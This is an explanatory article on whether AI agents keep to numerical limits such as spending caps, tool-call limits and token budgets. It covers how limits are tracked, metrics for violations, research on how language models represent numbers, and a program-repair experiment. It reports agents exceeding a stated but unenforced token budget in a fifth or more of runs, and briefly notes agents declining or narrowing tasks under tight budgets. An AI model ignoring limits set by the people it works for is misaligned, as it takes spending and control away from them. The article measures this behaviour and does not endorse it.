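# Do AI Agents Respect Numerical Limits Written into Their Instructions?

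## What a numerical limit asks of an agent

A numerical limit is a bound, in figures, on what an AI agent may spend, use or do. Examples are "spend at most $500", "no more than eight tool calls", "finish in twenty minutes" and, for a medicine, "never above 4 g a day". People usually write such limits in ordinary language, among the instructions that describe the task, and often no software enforces them. Keeping to a limit takes more than simple arithmetic, because the agent also has to know what the figure covers, remember it throughout a long run, track the total so far, and change its plan when it would otherwise exceed the limit.

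### Agents and their parts

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in a conversation and produces the next message one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The software developer Willison (2025) gives a similar definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writing that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

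A tool call is a structured request, for example the name of a purchasing tool with an item number and a quantity. Other software carries out the request and adds the result, such as a receipt, to the conversation. The model itself never runs anything, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *How tool use works*.

The harness is the program that executes the model's tool calls, keeps records and can stop the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of both together. This matters a good deal for limits, because the same model might keep to a budget in a harness that reports the running total after every purchase, but lose track of its spending in one that doesn't.

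A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in natural language, that shapes the model's behavior and is in place before the user types anything. Microsoft's *System prompt engineering* describes it as running behind the scenes. The application's operator writes the system prompt, and the user's request arrives as a separate message. A numerical limit can appear in either place. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* says the two differ in priority, which matters when the operator and user set conflicting limits.

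### Six steps

Keeping a limit breaks down into six steps.

1. Read the figure and its unit. Does "$500" include tax and delivery? Does a failed call count towards the eight? Even software counts differ: in Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide to giving Claude a token allowance, a worked example has a program send about 20,820 tokens over three turns while the budget falls by only 19,000, because the budget counts resent history once. Reading also depends on how the model represents the size of a number internally.

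2. Retain it over the run. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long the harness replaces the older messages with a summary, a process that developers call compaction. The system prompt goes out afresh with every request, but specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. An agent can reopen a file that the summary left out. It cannot reopen a spending limit that the user typed once, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that much of the context in real sessions consists of user instructions that exist nowhere else.

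3. Measure what the run has used so far. The agent must add up receipts, count its own calls or consult a clock, unless the harness supplies the total. Compaction is a hazard here too. In Anthropic's token-allowance feature the server keeps no memory of what the agent spent before a summary, so the developer has to pass the remainder forward or the countdown starts again from the full amount.

4. Project what the next action will add. A shop's price is knowable in advance; the tokens or minutes that a repair job will take are not. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, therefore ask for an interval: at each step the agent should give a lower and an upper bound on what it still needs, and raise an alert when completion becomes unlikely. They apply this to internal budgets, which the agent's own computation uses up, and to external ones, which its actions use up. Budget awareness is the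 ability to estimate what the run has used, what it still needs and whether the task fits.

5. Compare the sum of the two with the limit. This is the arithmetic proper, along with the small question of whether the wording allows the exact figure ("at most $500") or not ("under $500").

6. Act on the result: stop, choose a cheaper option or ask. A correct comparison achieves nothing unless it changes the next tool call.

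### A worked example

Suppose an agent is buying office supplies under a $500 cap that includes tax, and it has spent $445 of that. The next item on the list is priced at $52, and the local sales tax is 8%.

| | The agent's sum | The correct sum |
|---|---|---|
| Spent so far, with tax | $445.00 | $445.00 |
| Price of the next item | $52.00 | $52.00 |
| Tax on that item | left out | $4.16 |
| Total after the purchase | $497.00 | $501.16 |

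The agent buys the item and exceeds the cap by $1.16. Its mistake is in projection, where it adds a price without tax to a total with tax and gets $497. It does the other steps correctly: it reads the cap, keeps it in view, records past spending accurately, sees that $497 is less than $500, and acts on that comparison. With $55 left and tax at 8%, it could have bought a slightly cheaper product, listed at up to about $50.90.

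The receipt alone would not reveal this. An agent that correctly calculated $501.16 and bought the item anyway would leave the same receipt and the same excess, as would one that thought the $500 limit excluded tax. These failures need different remedies. A shopping tool that returns prices with tax would fix the faulty projection, but it would not help with an agent that knows the true total and buys the item anyway. To find the failed step, a researcher needs the agent's intermediate figures or an experiment that supplies one of them, such as giving the agent the correct projected total and seeing whether it still buys the item.

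Coupons and delivery fees make a budget harder to follow than tax does. In *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated shopping test, the budget applies to the final amount payable after both. Coupons lower the total and fees raise it, so an agent that works from listed prices can exceed the budget or reject a basket it could afford.

### Kinds of limit

A per-action limit caps each action, such as no payment above $20, while a cumulative limit caps the total over many actions, such as $40 a quarter. An agent can comply with a per-action limit without remembering its earlier payments, but it needs to track its total spending to comply with a cumulative one. Three payments of $15 in one quarter each satisfy the $20 limit, but the third brings the total to $45 and breaks the $40 limit.

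Limits on the number of actions need the same distinction. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tool use under constraints, sets separate limits on rounds of interaction, total tool calls, calls to a particular tool and parallel calls. An agent with plenty of calls left overall may have used up its allowance for the one tool it needs.

Limits also differ in shape. A cap sets only an upper bound, while a range sets both a lower and an upper bound, as with the parallel calls in the benchmark by Ye and colleagues. A target, such as "around $300", is a figure to come close to. Spending $120 would miss that target by a long way, though it would stay within a $300 cap. A target doesn't specify how close is close enough, so someone has to choose a tolerance before scoring it. Li and colleagues do this by attaching an interval to each "around N" budget.

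Limits also differ in how they are enforced. A stated limit is a number written in the agent's instructions, with nothing outside the model to enforce it. An enforced limit is applied by software outside the model, whatever the model decides. Anthropic offers both for tokens. Its task budget is advisory. Claude receives a running countdown and may exceed the budget when stopping partway through an action would do more harm than finishing it. A separate setting cuts off the output of any single request at a fixed length. For money, *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending cap that pauses an agent's session when the cost reaches the cap.

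When a limit is both stated to an agent and enforced by software, a total within the limit doesn't show that the agent obeyed. In the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, the model knows its limits and a checking program also applies them. Calls beyond the permitted total have no effect, and a run that exceeds its permitted rounds ends. Disobedience therefore shows up only in the agent's attempts to exceed a limit. If an agent limited to eight calls attempts a ninth and the program refuses it, the total stays at eight because the program enforced the limit. An agent that runs up a large bill without having been given a limit has not disobeyed an instruction.

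### How often, and by how much

The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent broke the limit. Overshoot is how far past the limit a violating run went, measured in the limit's unit or as a percentage of the limit. In the example above, the overshoot was $1.16, or 0.23% of the cap. One extra call under a cap of eight is an overshoot of 12.5%.

Either figure alone can mislead. Imagine that agent A breaks a $500 cap in 20 of 100 runs, by $1 each time, and agent B breaks it once, by $4,000. By violation rate B is twenty times better, yet B's excess averages $40 per run and A's averages 20 cents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) keeps frequency and severity apart for this reason, and then combines them in a safety score:

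safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

where the last term is the average severity among violating runs only. The product is handy for ranking agents, but it loses information. An agent that overspends by $100 in 40 runs out of 100 has the same average excess as agent B, and its owner has a different problem, one of steady leakage instead of a rare disaster. Which figure matters more depends on the limit. A few cents over a grocery budget may be of no consequence, while for the maximum dose of a dangerous drug any overshoot at all may be too much.

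Neither figure measures whether the agent completed the task. An agent that buys nothing has a violation rate of zero. Anthropic also warns that Claude may decline a task, reduce its scope or stop early when the token budget is plainly too small. A report of a low violation rate should therefore include the completion rate.

### Small errors over many decisions

A long run gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If it makes N decisions, each correct with probability p and each independent of the others, the chance that all of them are correct is p multiplied by itself N times:

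P(all correct) = p^N

With p = 0.99 and N = 50 this comes to 0.605, so an agent that is 99% reliable per decision gets through 50 decisions without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues note that the chance drops below one half at 69 steps. The chance of getting through 50 decisions without a mistake is 95% if the agent is 99.9% reliable per decision, and under 8% if it is 95% reliable. The same multiplication applies across whole runs. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

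Real errors are seldom independent, which can greatly change the chance of a faultless run. If each decision is 99% reliable on average, the chance of making 50 decisions without an error can be anywhere from 50% to 99%. It is 99% if all the errors fall in the same runs, for instance because the agent misreads the limit at the start of one run in a hundred and then gets every decision wrong. It is 50% if no run contains more than one error. Clustering makes clean runs more common but concentrates more errors in the runs that fail, which is another reason to record overshoot as well as the violation rate.

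An error can also persist until the agent corrects it. If the agent forgets a $30 receipt early on, its running total stays $30 too low at every later comparison. This does no harm while $300 remains, but near the cap it can lead the agent to overspend. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model that uses made-up rates. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If errors are never corrected, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, about 60% survive. For a spending limit, the agent might correct the error simply by adding up the receipts again before each purchase.

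The risk per step may also change during a run. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed constant risk as the natural starting assumption for AI agents, but he withdrew it in February 2026 and now holds, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk falls as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that success rates pooled over many tasks cannot establish this. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.1% risk of failure at every step, and half are hard, with a 5% risk. The average risk at the first step is about 2.6%. After 50 steps most of the hard tasks have failed, and the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 0.5%, although no single task has become safer. Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations, but only under further assumptions. The 60% figure is therefore best treated as a baseline,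 and measuring an agent's actual record over 50 purchases requires runs with 50 purchases.

### Staying under a limit and responding to it

Suppose an agent is told to make at most eight tool calls and makes five. It stayed within the limit, but if the task needs five calls, it would have made five anyway, so the run doesn't show whether the instruction had an effect. Conversely, an agent that makes nine calls under the same limit, when it would otherwise have made fourteen, has broken the limit but very probably responded to it.

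A limit tests obedience only when it binds, meaning that the agent would otherwise exceed it. This is easy to overlook when limits are generous. Anthropic advises developers to measure token use without a budget first, then start with a budget at the 99th percentile of that use, the amount that 99 in 100 runs stay within. This is sensible engineering, but an agent that ignored the budget would still stay within it 99% of the time.

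Testing whether a numerical limit changes an agent's behaviour requires running the same tasks without the limit or with a different figure. Runs without a limit show whether the instruction as a whole has an effect. Runs with different caps, such as four, eight and sixteen calls, show whether the number itself does, since any mention of a budget might lead an agent to make fewer calls regardless of the figure. Each condition needs many runs because an agent's behaviour varies from one run to the next.

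Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, go further by separating the effect of stating a limit from the effect of enforcing it. They argue that records of past spending cannot separate the two, because a run that failed after spending little looks the same as one that the cap cut short. Their experiment gives agents program-repair tasks under five conditions: no budget; a budget stated in the prompt but not enforced; a budget enforced by the software but not stated; a budget both stated and enforced; and a budget enforced but not stated, with an irrelevant sentence about as long as the budget statement added to the prompt, which mentions only that the task belongs to a batch of automated evaluations. The irrelevant sentence serves as a control, because adding any sentence to a prompt can change what a model does, and researchers might otherwise credit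 the stated budget with an effect that any sentence would have had.

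## How language models represent the size of a number

An agent's ability to read a limit and compare a running total with it depends on how its language model represents the size of a number. Researchers have studied this mostly in small open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. They have found some structure that tracks a number's rough size and some that tracks its exact digits. The difference matters when a total is close to a limit.

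### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model receives a number as one or more tokens. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) examines two models that split numbers differently. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters, has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B uses one token per digit. Llama's token for 500 is only an entry in its vocabulary, so whatever the model has learned about how big 500 is comes from its training text.

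The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises each list based on the surrounding text, and the revised lists are called activations. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity, such as a number's size, from a language model's activations. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum:

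estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the entries of the activation. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on numbers whose size they know, then test the probe on numbers they left out of the fitting.

If a number's size can be read accurately from a model's activations, the information is present, but the model may not use it. One way to test whether it does is activation patching, in which researchers save an activation from one prompt, insert it while the model processes another, and see whether the answer changes.

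### A compressed number line

On a logarithmic number line, equal ratios take up equal distances. The gap between 500 and 1,000 is as wide as the gap between 5 and 10, and $505 is as far from $500 as $1.01 is from $1. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, found roughly this arrangement in several open models. They collected activations for numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten, and projected them onto the direction along which they varied most. They then compared the length of each step between powers of ten with the length of the step before, a ratio that would be 10 on an evenly spaced line and 1 on a logarithmic one. The ratio was 1.05 in Mistral 7B, 0.83 in Llama 2 7B and 1.33 in a small Llama 3.2 model, all much closer to 1 than to 10. The result for Llama 3.1 8B was less clear, because its numbers were only loosely in order along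 that direction.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes on addition questions containing numbers of two to ten digits. The probes predicted the logarithm of each number, and their readings correlated closely with the true values. This fits a logarithmic line quite well. The title may seem to suggest otherwise, but "linearly" refers to the probe rather than the spacing of the numbers. At every layer, fewer than half of the readings came within 1% of the true number.

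Zhu and colleagues then pushed Mistral 7B's activations along the probe's direction, towards larger numbers, and the model gave a larger sum than before in up to 73% of cases. So the direction affects the answer, although this is a loose test, since any increase counted as a success.

Their patching experiment suggests instead that the model handles numbers digit by digit. While the model was adding 5678 and 1234, the researchers replaced the activation at a single digit with the activation from the same position in 9999. Replacing it at the 5 changed the answer from 6,912 to 10,912, as if the first number had been 9678. Replacing it at the 7 raised the answer by only 20. Some digit-by-digit handling is unsurprising because Mistral 7B reads every digit as a separate token, but a model that added two overall magnitudes would not behave this way.

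### Circles and helices

Levy and Geva argue that models store a number's digits separately. In their account, each decimal digit t has a place on its own circle, like an hour on a clock face:

digit t → (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, so 9 sits next to 0. Probes based on this layout recovered every digit of an unseen number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B. In most other number bases, the same method succeeded less than 20% of the time. Reading the whole number as a single position on one very large circle worked less than 1% of the time.

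To test whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit's representation halfway around its circle, which should change the digit by five and turn 375 into 325. The model then produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, and a number close to it in about half. A linear shift aimed at a particular number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles clearly affect the model's output, but the low rate of exact hits means the model may also use other representations, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

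A sinusoidal code is a close relative. It places the whole number on several circles at once, each with a different period, the amount by which the number must grow to complete one turn. With periods that are powers of ten, the code is

code(n) = [cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100), cos(2πn/1000), sin(2πn/1000), …]

The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, so 500, 510 and 520 share a position on it. The circles with periods 100 and 1,000 track where the number falls within its hundred and its thousand. On the circle with period 1,000, 500 and 505 are only 1.8 degrees apart, a difference that a little noise could hide. They are 18 degrees apart on the circle with period 100 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 10.

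Adding n itself as another entry stretches the circles into a helix, a spiral that climbs as it turns. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted such a helix, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, to three models adding numbers below 100. They then patched the fitted helix into one of the models, GPT-J, in place of the real activation for one of the numbers. This restored the model's support for the right answer 86% as well as the real activation did, compared with 37% for a polynomial curve with as many terms. Deleting the helix from the activations hurt addition about as much as deleting the activations entirely. The helix explained less for some other tasks, such as whole-number division.

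Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest why a model might need circles. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations (R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit) and tried to add numbers along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time, so a line that fits almost perfectly can still be too imprecise for exact arithmetic. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 46% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28%, as if the model had read the fast circle correctly and a slow one wrongly.

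*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) extended the sinusoidal account to models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. A probe designed for wave patterns read the numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly from the embeddings, before any layer had processed them. In Llama 3 1B it failed on only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When the researchers adjusted those four embeddings to fit the pattern, the error rate in additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment is small, but it shows that imprecise number representations cause some arithmetic mistakes. OLMo 2 32B, however, showed little of the wave pattern and still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can evidently do accurate arithmetic without it.

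### Rough size and exact digits together

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) argues that these findings conflict mainly because the researchers used different methods. Weber's law of human perception holds that the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 110 can just tell 1,000 from 1,100. Similarly, on a logarithmic number line, 100 and 110 are as far apart as 1,000 and 1,100.

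Cacioli recorded activations for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and measured the distance between the activations for every pair. In Llama 3 8B, at the layers with the clearest pattern, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14 to 32%. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, which is why linear probes can work on it. When Cacioli separated the effects of log-magnitude and digit count, log-magnitude explained 55 to 63% of the variance in distance and digit count explained 8 to 15%.

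This is better evidence about the overall shape of the representation than about how models encode digits. Digit count is only how many digits a number has, whereas Levy and Geva's circles encode which digits they are. Of the 26 numbers, all those above 15 end in zero, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a code for the last digit. Cacioli planned to search for repeating waves only if the smooth curves fitted badly, which they didn't. The most likely explanation is that rough size mainly determines how the activations are arranged, while components that account for little of the variance encode the exact digits.

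The layer with the strongest logarithmic pattern doesn't necessarily have the most influence on the model's answers. Cacioli nudged Llama's activations along the size direction while it made approximate comparisons. In an early layer, where the pattern was weak, this shifted the answers about four times as much as nudges in random directions did. In a late layer, where the pattern was strongest, it shifted them only 1.2 times as much. Even the early-layer effect was modest, at under three percentage points.

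### A total of $505 under a $500 cap

Each account implies a different pattern of mistakes near a limit.

| Account | Total just over the limit | Very large numbers | Another notation or unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic line | Mistakes become more common as the gap shrinks in percentage terms | The percentage error stays about the same, so the error in dollars grows | Few extra mistakes, if all forms share one line |
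| Digit circles | A gap of $5 is no harder to see than a gap of $50 | Each extra digit is another chance of a mistake | Mistakes where the digits don't line up, as with 5.7 × 10² and 580 |
| Helix or sinusoidal code | Small gaps are clear, but a total may be off by exactly 10 or 100 | The code needs slower circles, or several tokens combined | Mistakes unless the model first converts both figures to the same code |

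Suppose an agent has a $500 cap and its total has reached $505. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, measured how precisely linear probes can read a number's size. In Mistral 7B, the median error was 2.3% on short artificial questions. At $500 that is

0.023 × $500 = $11.50

The $5 overspend is 1% of the cap, less than half the median error of 2.3%, so a comparison based on such readings could easily be wrong. Yuchi and colleagues found that comparing two probe readings did no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. With a $500 cap, that range includes every total over the cap, up to about $574. For numbers in scientific papers, the median error was 19.06%, or about $95 at this cap.

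Comparing digit by digit avoids the problem. The hundreds digits are both 5 and the tens digits are both 0, but the units digits are 5 and 0, so $505 is larger than $500. However, misreading a single digit can cause a large error. A model that took the first digit of 505 for a 4 would read the total as $405, which is $95 under the limit.

Levy and Geva's behavioural test suggests that Llama 3 8B represents numbers digit by digit rather than by rough size. They gave the model pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit and asked which was larger. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If it had relied on rough size, it should have made many more mistakes on pairs such as 121 and 122 than on pairs such as 121 and 521. On ordinary pairs of numbers written in digits, Cacioli found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, from the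 Chinese company Alibaba, were right 99.9% of the time.

The most detailed account of how a model carries out a comparison points the other way, at least for numbers that differ in their first digit. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5 7B for the larger of two two-digit numbers and traced the computation from layer to layer:

1. The model encodes the size of each number along a single direction, even though the activations as a whole form a curve.
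2. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copies the first number's size to the position of the second.
3. The model adds the two together. Because each has its own direction, they form a flat plane on which every pair of numbers has a place.
4. Individual neurons compare the numbers within small regions of the plane, for instance only when both are fairly large.
5. Later neurons combine these local verdicts into one signal for which position holds the larger number.

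The evidence is causal. When the researchers patched activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The patch had transferred the result that the first number is larger, not the number 60. Moving an activation around the plane changed the answer in the predicted direction, and freezing 12 of the neurons that compare the numbers greatly weakened the effect.

The numbers in each test pair always had different first digits, though, so the tests included close pairs such as 49 and 50 but not pairs such as 47 and 41. No experiment has yet shown which mechanism a model uses to compare numbers that share their first two digits, such as a $500 cap and a $505 total. The model may well use rough size when that is enough to tell the numbers apart, and digits otherwise.

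### What a probe reads and what the model answers

Yuchi and colleagues found that when two numbers are written in different notations, a model's activations indicate which is larger much more reliably than its answers do. They tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A linear probe on the activations picked the larger number more than 90% of the time. When asked in words which number was larger, after seeing one worked example, the same models were right only 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no mistakes.

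| Model | Probe | Asked in words | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the probe's error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average of all seven | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, while each model saw a single example. Some models also seem to have misunderstood the task. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose the second number, apparently because the right answer came second in the example. When the researchers reversed the example, Llama 2 chose the first number every time. Representing size more accurately would not fix this error, because the models were not using the numbers at all.

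Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, closed most of the gap. After training on the same 8,000 pairs, the models' average accuracy when answering in words rose from 57.3% to 91.6%. The researchers then repeated the training with an extra objective that rewarded activations from which a probe could read the right answer. This added another 3.2 points on average, though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did slightly worse. The gain suggests that clearer internal comparisons lead to better answers. But Yuchi and colleagues did not alter activations while a model was answering, so their evidence is less direct than evidence from patching.

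Two larger models from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, did much better when asked in words, scoring 94% and 92%. Their mistakes were concentrated in pairs of close numbers. When the numbers differed by less than about 7%, the larger models were right 75 to 85% of the time, and the small models were near chance. OpenAI does not publish these models' activations, so nobody outside the company can check whether the activations contain the correct comparison when the answer is wrong.

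Models that process images can also be better at comparing quantities than at counting them. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one model compared quantities of 50 to 99 objects correctly more than 70% of the time but never gave the exact count.

Likewise, the activations of an agent with a budget may encode that the total is over the cap even when the agent goes ahead with the purchase. Detecting this would require probing the activations at the moment of purchase, which none of these studies did.

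### Units, notations and long numbers

Limits and running totals often arrive in different forms. A user may set a limit of twenty minutes while a tool reports 1,250 seconds. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied such comparisons for lengths and masses in Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For two quantities with numerals r₁ and r₂, in units of size s₁ and s₂, they defined a margin:

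margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

A positive margin means the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Accuracy was high when the margin was far from zero and fell sharply when it was close to zero.

Sasaki and colleagues found that the models compare quantities by weighing two separate cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, rather than by converting both quantities to a common unit and making small errors in the comparison. They tested this with the smallest Qwen3 model on pairs of metric lengths that were close in size. A simple formula based only on which numeral and which unit was larger explained 76% of the variation in the model's preferences, while the true margin between the lengths explained 2%. When the researchers changed the activations directly,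 altering the parts that encode the difference in numerals or the difference in units moved the answers more than altering the parts that encode each quantity on a common scale.

The models were least reliable when the numeral and unit cues disagreed and nearly cancelled out. One example is a limit of 4 g and a total of 4,500 mg. The numeral 4,500 is far larger than 4, which favours the total, but a milligram is a thousandth of a gram, which favours the limit. In base-10 logarithms, the two cues are about 3.05 and −3, which leaves a margin of only 0.05 even though the total exceeds the limit by an eighth. The same comparison needs no conversion if the amounts are written as 4.5 g and 4 g.

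The models Cacioli tested did even worse with durations. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were at chance when comparing durations or distances in mixed units, although their activations arranged both in order along logarithmic lines. "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" lay in different places, so the lines did not line up across units. Cacioli planned to repeat the test with a single unit but did not, so it is unclear whether the models failed at converting units or at comparing quantities.

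Language models represent a number differently when it is written in words instead of figures. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found that, for the numbers 1 to 9, figures such as "3" and words such as "three" occupy separate regions of the representation space, although the numbers keep much the same arrangement within each. This fits with Cacioli's finding that Llama 3 8B got 78.5% of comparisons between phrases such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" right, far below its score on plain digits.

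If the reading error stays at 2.3%, it grows from $11.50 at $500 to $115,000 at $5 million. A digit code avoids this growing error, but longer numbers give it more digits to get right, and in most models a number above 999 takes up several tokens that the model must combine. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a break even below that point, as GPT-J places three-digit numbers apart from smaller ones. In the experiments by Yuchi and colleagues, the models' stated answers became less accurate as numbers grew longer, while the probe that compared the two numbers stayed accurate. The models seem to have kept the information but failed to use it in their answers.

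### From isolated numbers to working agents

Nearly all these experiments used small open models and asked for an immediate answer about one or two numbers. An agent's task can be harder, because its limit may appear thousands of tokens earlier and its total may be spread over a dozen receipts. But an agent can also write the total out in full before deciding, or compare the numbers in code, which evaluates 505 > 500 correctly every time. We therefore can't use a probe result from a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate how often an agent will exceed its budget.

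The experiments help identify when a faulty comparison could explain why an agent exceeded its limit. If a capable agent sees a limit of "$500" and a total of "$505" in plain digits and buys anyway, it is unlikely to have misjudged which is larger. Such a mistake is more likely when the limit and the total are in different units or notations, or when the agent never writes the total down and relies on a rough impression of what it has spent. Stating both figures in digits and in the same unit should remove much of that risk, although none of these studies tested this on an agent.

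## Experiments on token budgets

Token budgets are a convenient way to test whether agents keep to limits. The software that runs a model counts tokens exactly, so nobody has to judge whether a run went over. Unlike elapsed time, the count doesn't depend on how busy the server is. The running total is also available before each call to the model, so researchers can state a budget in the prompt, enforce it in software, do both or do neither.

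### A budget, a cap and a placebo

Nabi and colleagues tested all four combinations, plus a placebo, in a program-repair experiment of 5,835 runs, including the runs used to set the caps. Each task was a short Python program with a bug. The harness sent the program to the model, ran the model's corrected version against hidden tests and reported only how many tests it passed. The model could then try again, for up to ten attempts in total. Nearly all the evidence comes from a compressed version of one open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. A smaller model, Qwen3 4B, solved 11% of its tasks without a cap and none with one, so its runs provide little evidence about budgets.

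The main comparison used 136 tasks, each run four times per condition, and a budget of 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts. The budget sentence in the system prompt began "This task has a total budget of 1,532 tokens" and added that input and output both count. The placebo sentence described the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations". The harness enforced the cap by ending a run if the tokens used so far, the expected length of the next prompt and a 512-token reserve for the reply totaled more than 1,532.

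| Sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced? | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run | Tokens per solved task | Runs that hit a token limit (of 544) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 | 136, at a hidden 40,000 |
| Budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 | 121, at a hidden 40,000 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 | 253, at the cap |
| Placebo | Yes | 60.7% | 602 | 992 | 214, at the cap |
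| Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 | 229, at the cap |

With the cap in force, the share of tasks solved was 2.8 percentage points lower when the cap was announced than with the placebo (95% confidence interval for the difference −6.2 to +0.7). The interval excludes a 10-point effect in either direction, which Nabi and colleagues had decided beforehand was the size that would matter. In a follow-up with a tighter cap of 1,000 tokens, the difference was −4.2 points (−8.1 to −0.2), so the announcement, if it had any effect, slightly reduced the share of tasks solved.

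Telling agents about the cap raised the share of tasks they solved by 4.4 points, compared with the same cap and no added sentence. An irrelevant placebo sentence raised it by 7.2 points. Without the placebo, the experiment would have seemed to show that knowing about the cap helped. Nabi and colleagues tested only one placebo, so they can't tell whether any extra sentence would do the same or whether the placebo's mention of an evaluation mattered.

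Enforcing the token budget had a far larger effect than any wording of the instructions. It cut the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points and the tokens spent per solved task by a factor of about twelve.

### When nothing enforces the budget

In the condition most relevant to obedience, the prompt stated the 1,532-token budget but nothing enforced it. Those runs averaged 9,281 tokens, about six times the budget, compared with 10,088 when the prompt didn't mention one. That 8% reduction looks like a modest response.

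The averages hide what happened, though. Runs without an enforced cap still had a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, which the prompt did not mention. With the budget stated, 121 of the 544 runs (22%) reached that ceiling. Without it, 136 did (25%). Each of these runs used as many tokens as dozens of ordinary ones, so having 15 fewer of them lowers the average by about

15 × 40,000 / 544 ≈ 1,100 tokens

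which is more than the whole difference of 807. Stating the budget may have prevented a few runaway runs, but there is no sign that it made the other runs any shorter. Even the drop from 136 to 121 may have little to do with the budget, because no condition combined the placebo sentence with an absence of enforcement.

The 22% of runs that reached the ceiling exceeded the budget about 25-fold, so the violation rate was at least 22%. Agents that received the same budget sentence but worked under a real cap hit the cap 42% of the time and otherwise solved their tasks within the budget. The true violation rate therefore probably lies between 22% and about 42%.

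Exceeding the budget often helped agents solve the task. With the same prompt, they solved 57.9% of tasks when the cap was enforced and 76.5% when it wasn't, so nearly a fifth of all runs without enforcement succeeded only after exceeding the cap.

It would be harsh to call all of this disobedience, because the sentence gave a budget but no instruction to stay within it. The harness also prompted the model for another attempt after every failure. The model had no action for stopping, though it could write shorter programs or end the run by sending three replies in a row without code. In the main conditions it also had no meter, so it would have had to estimate its own token count.

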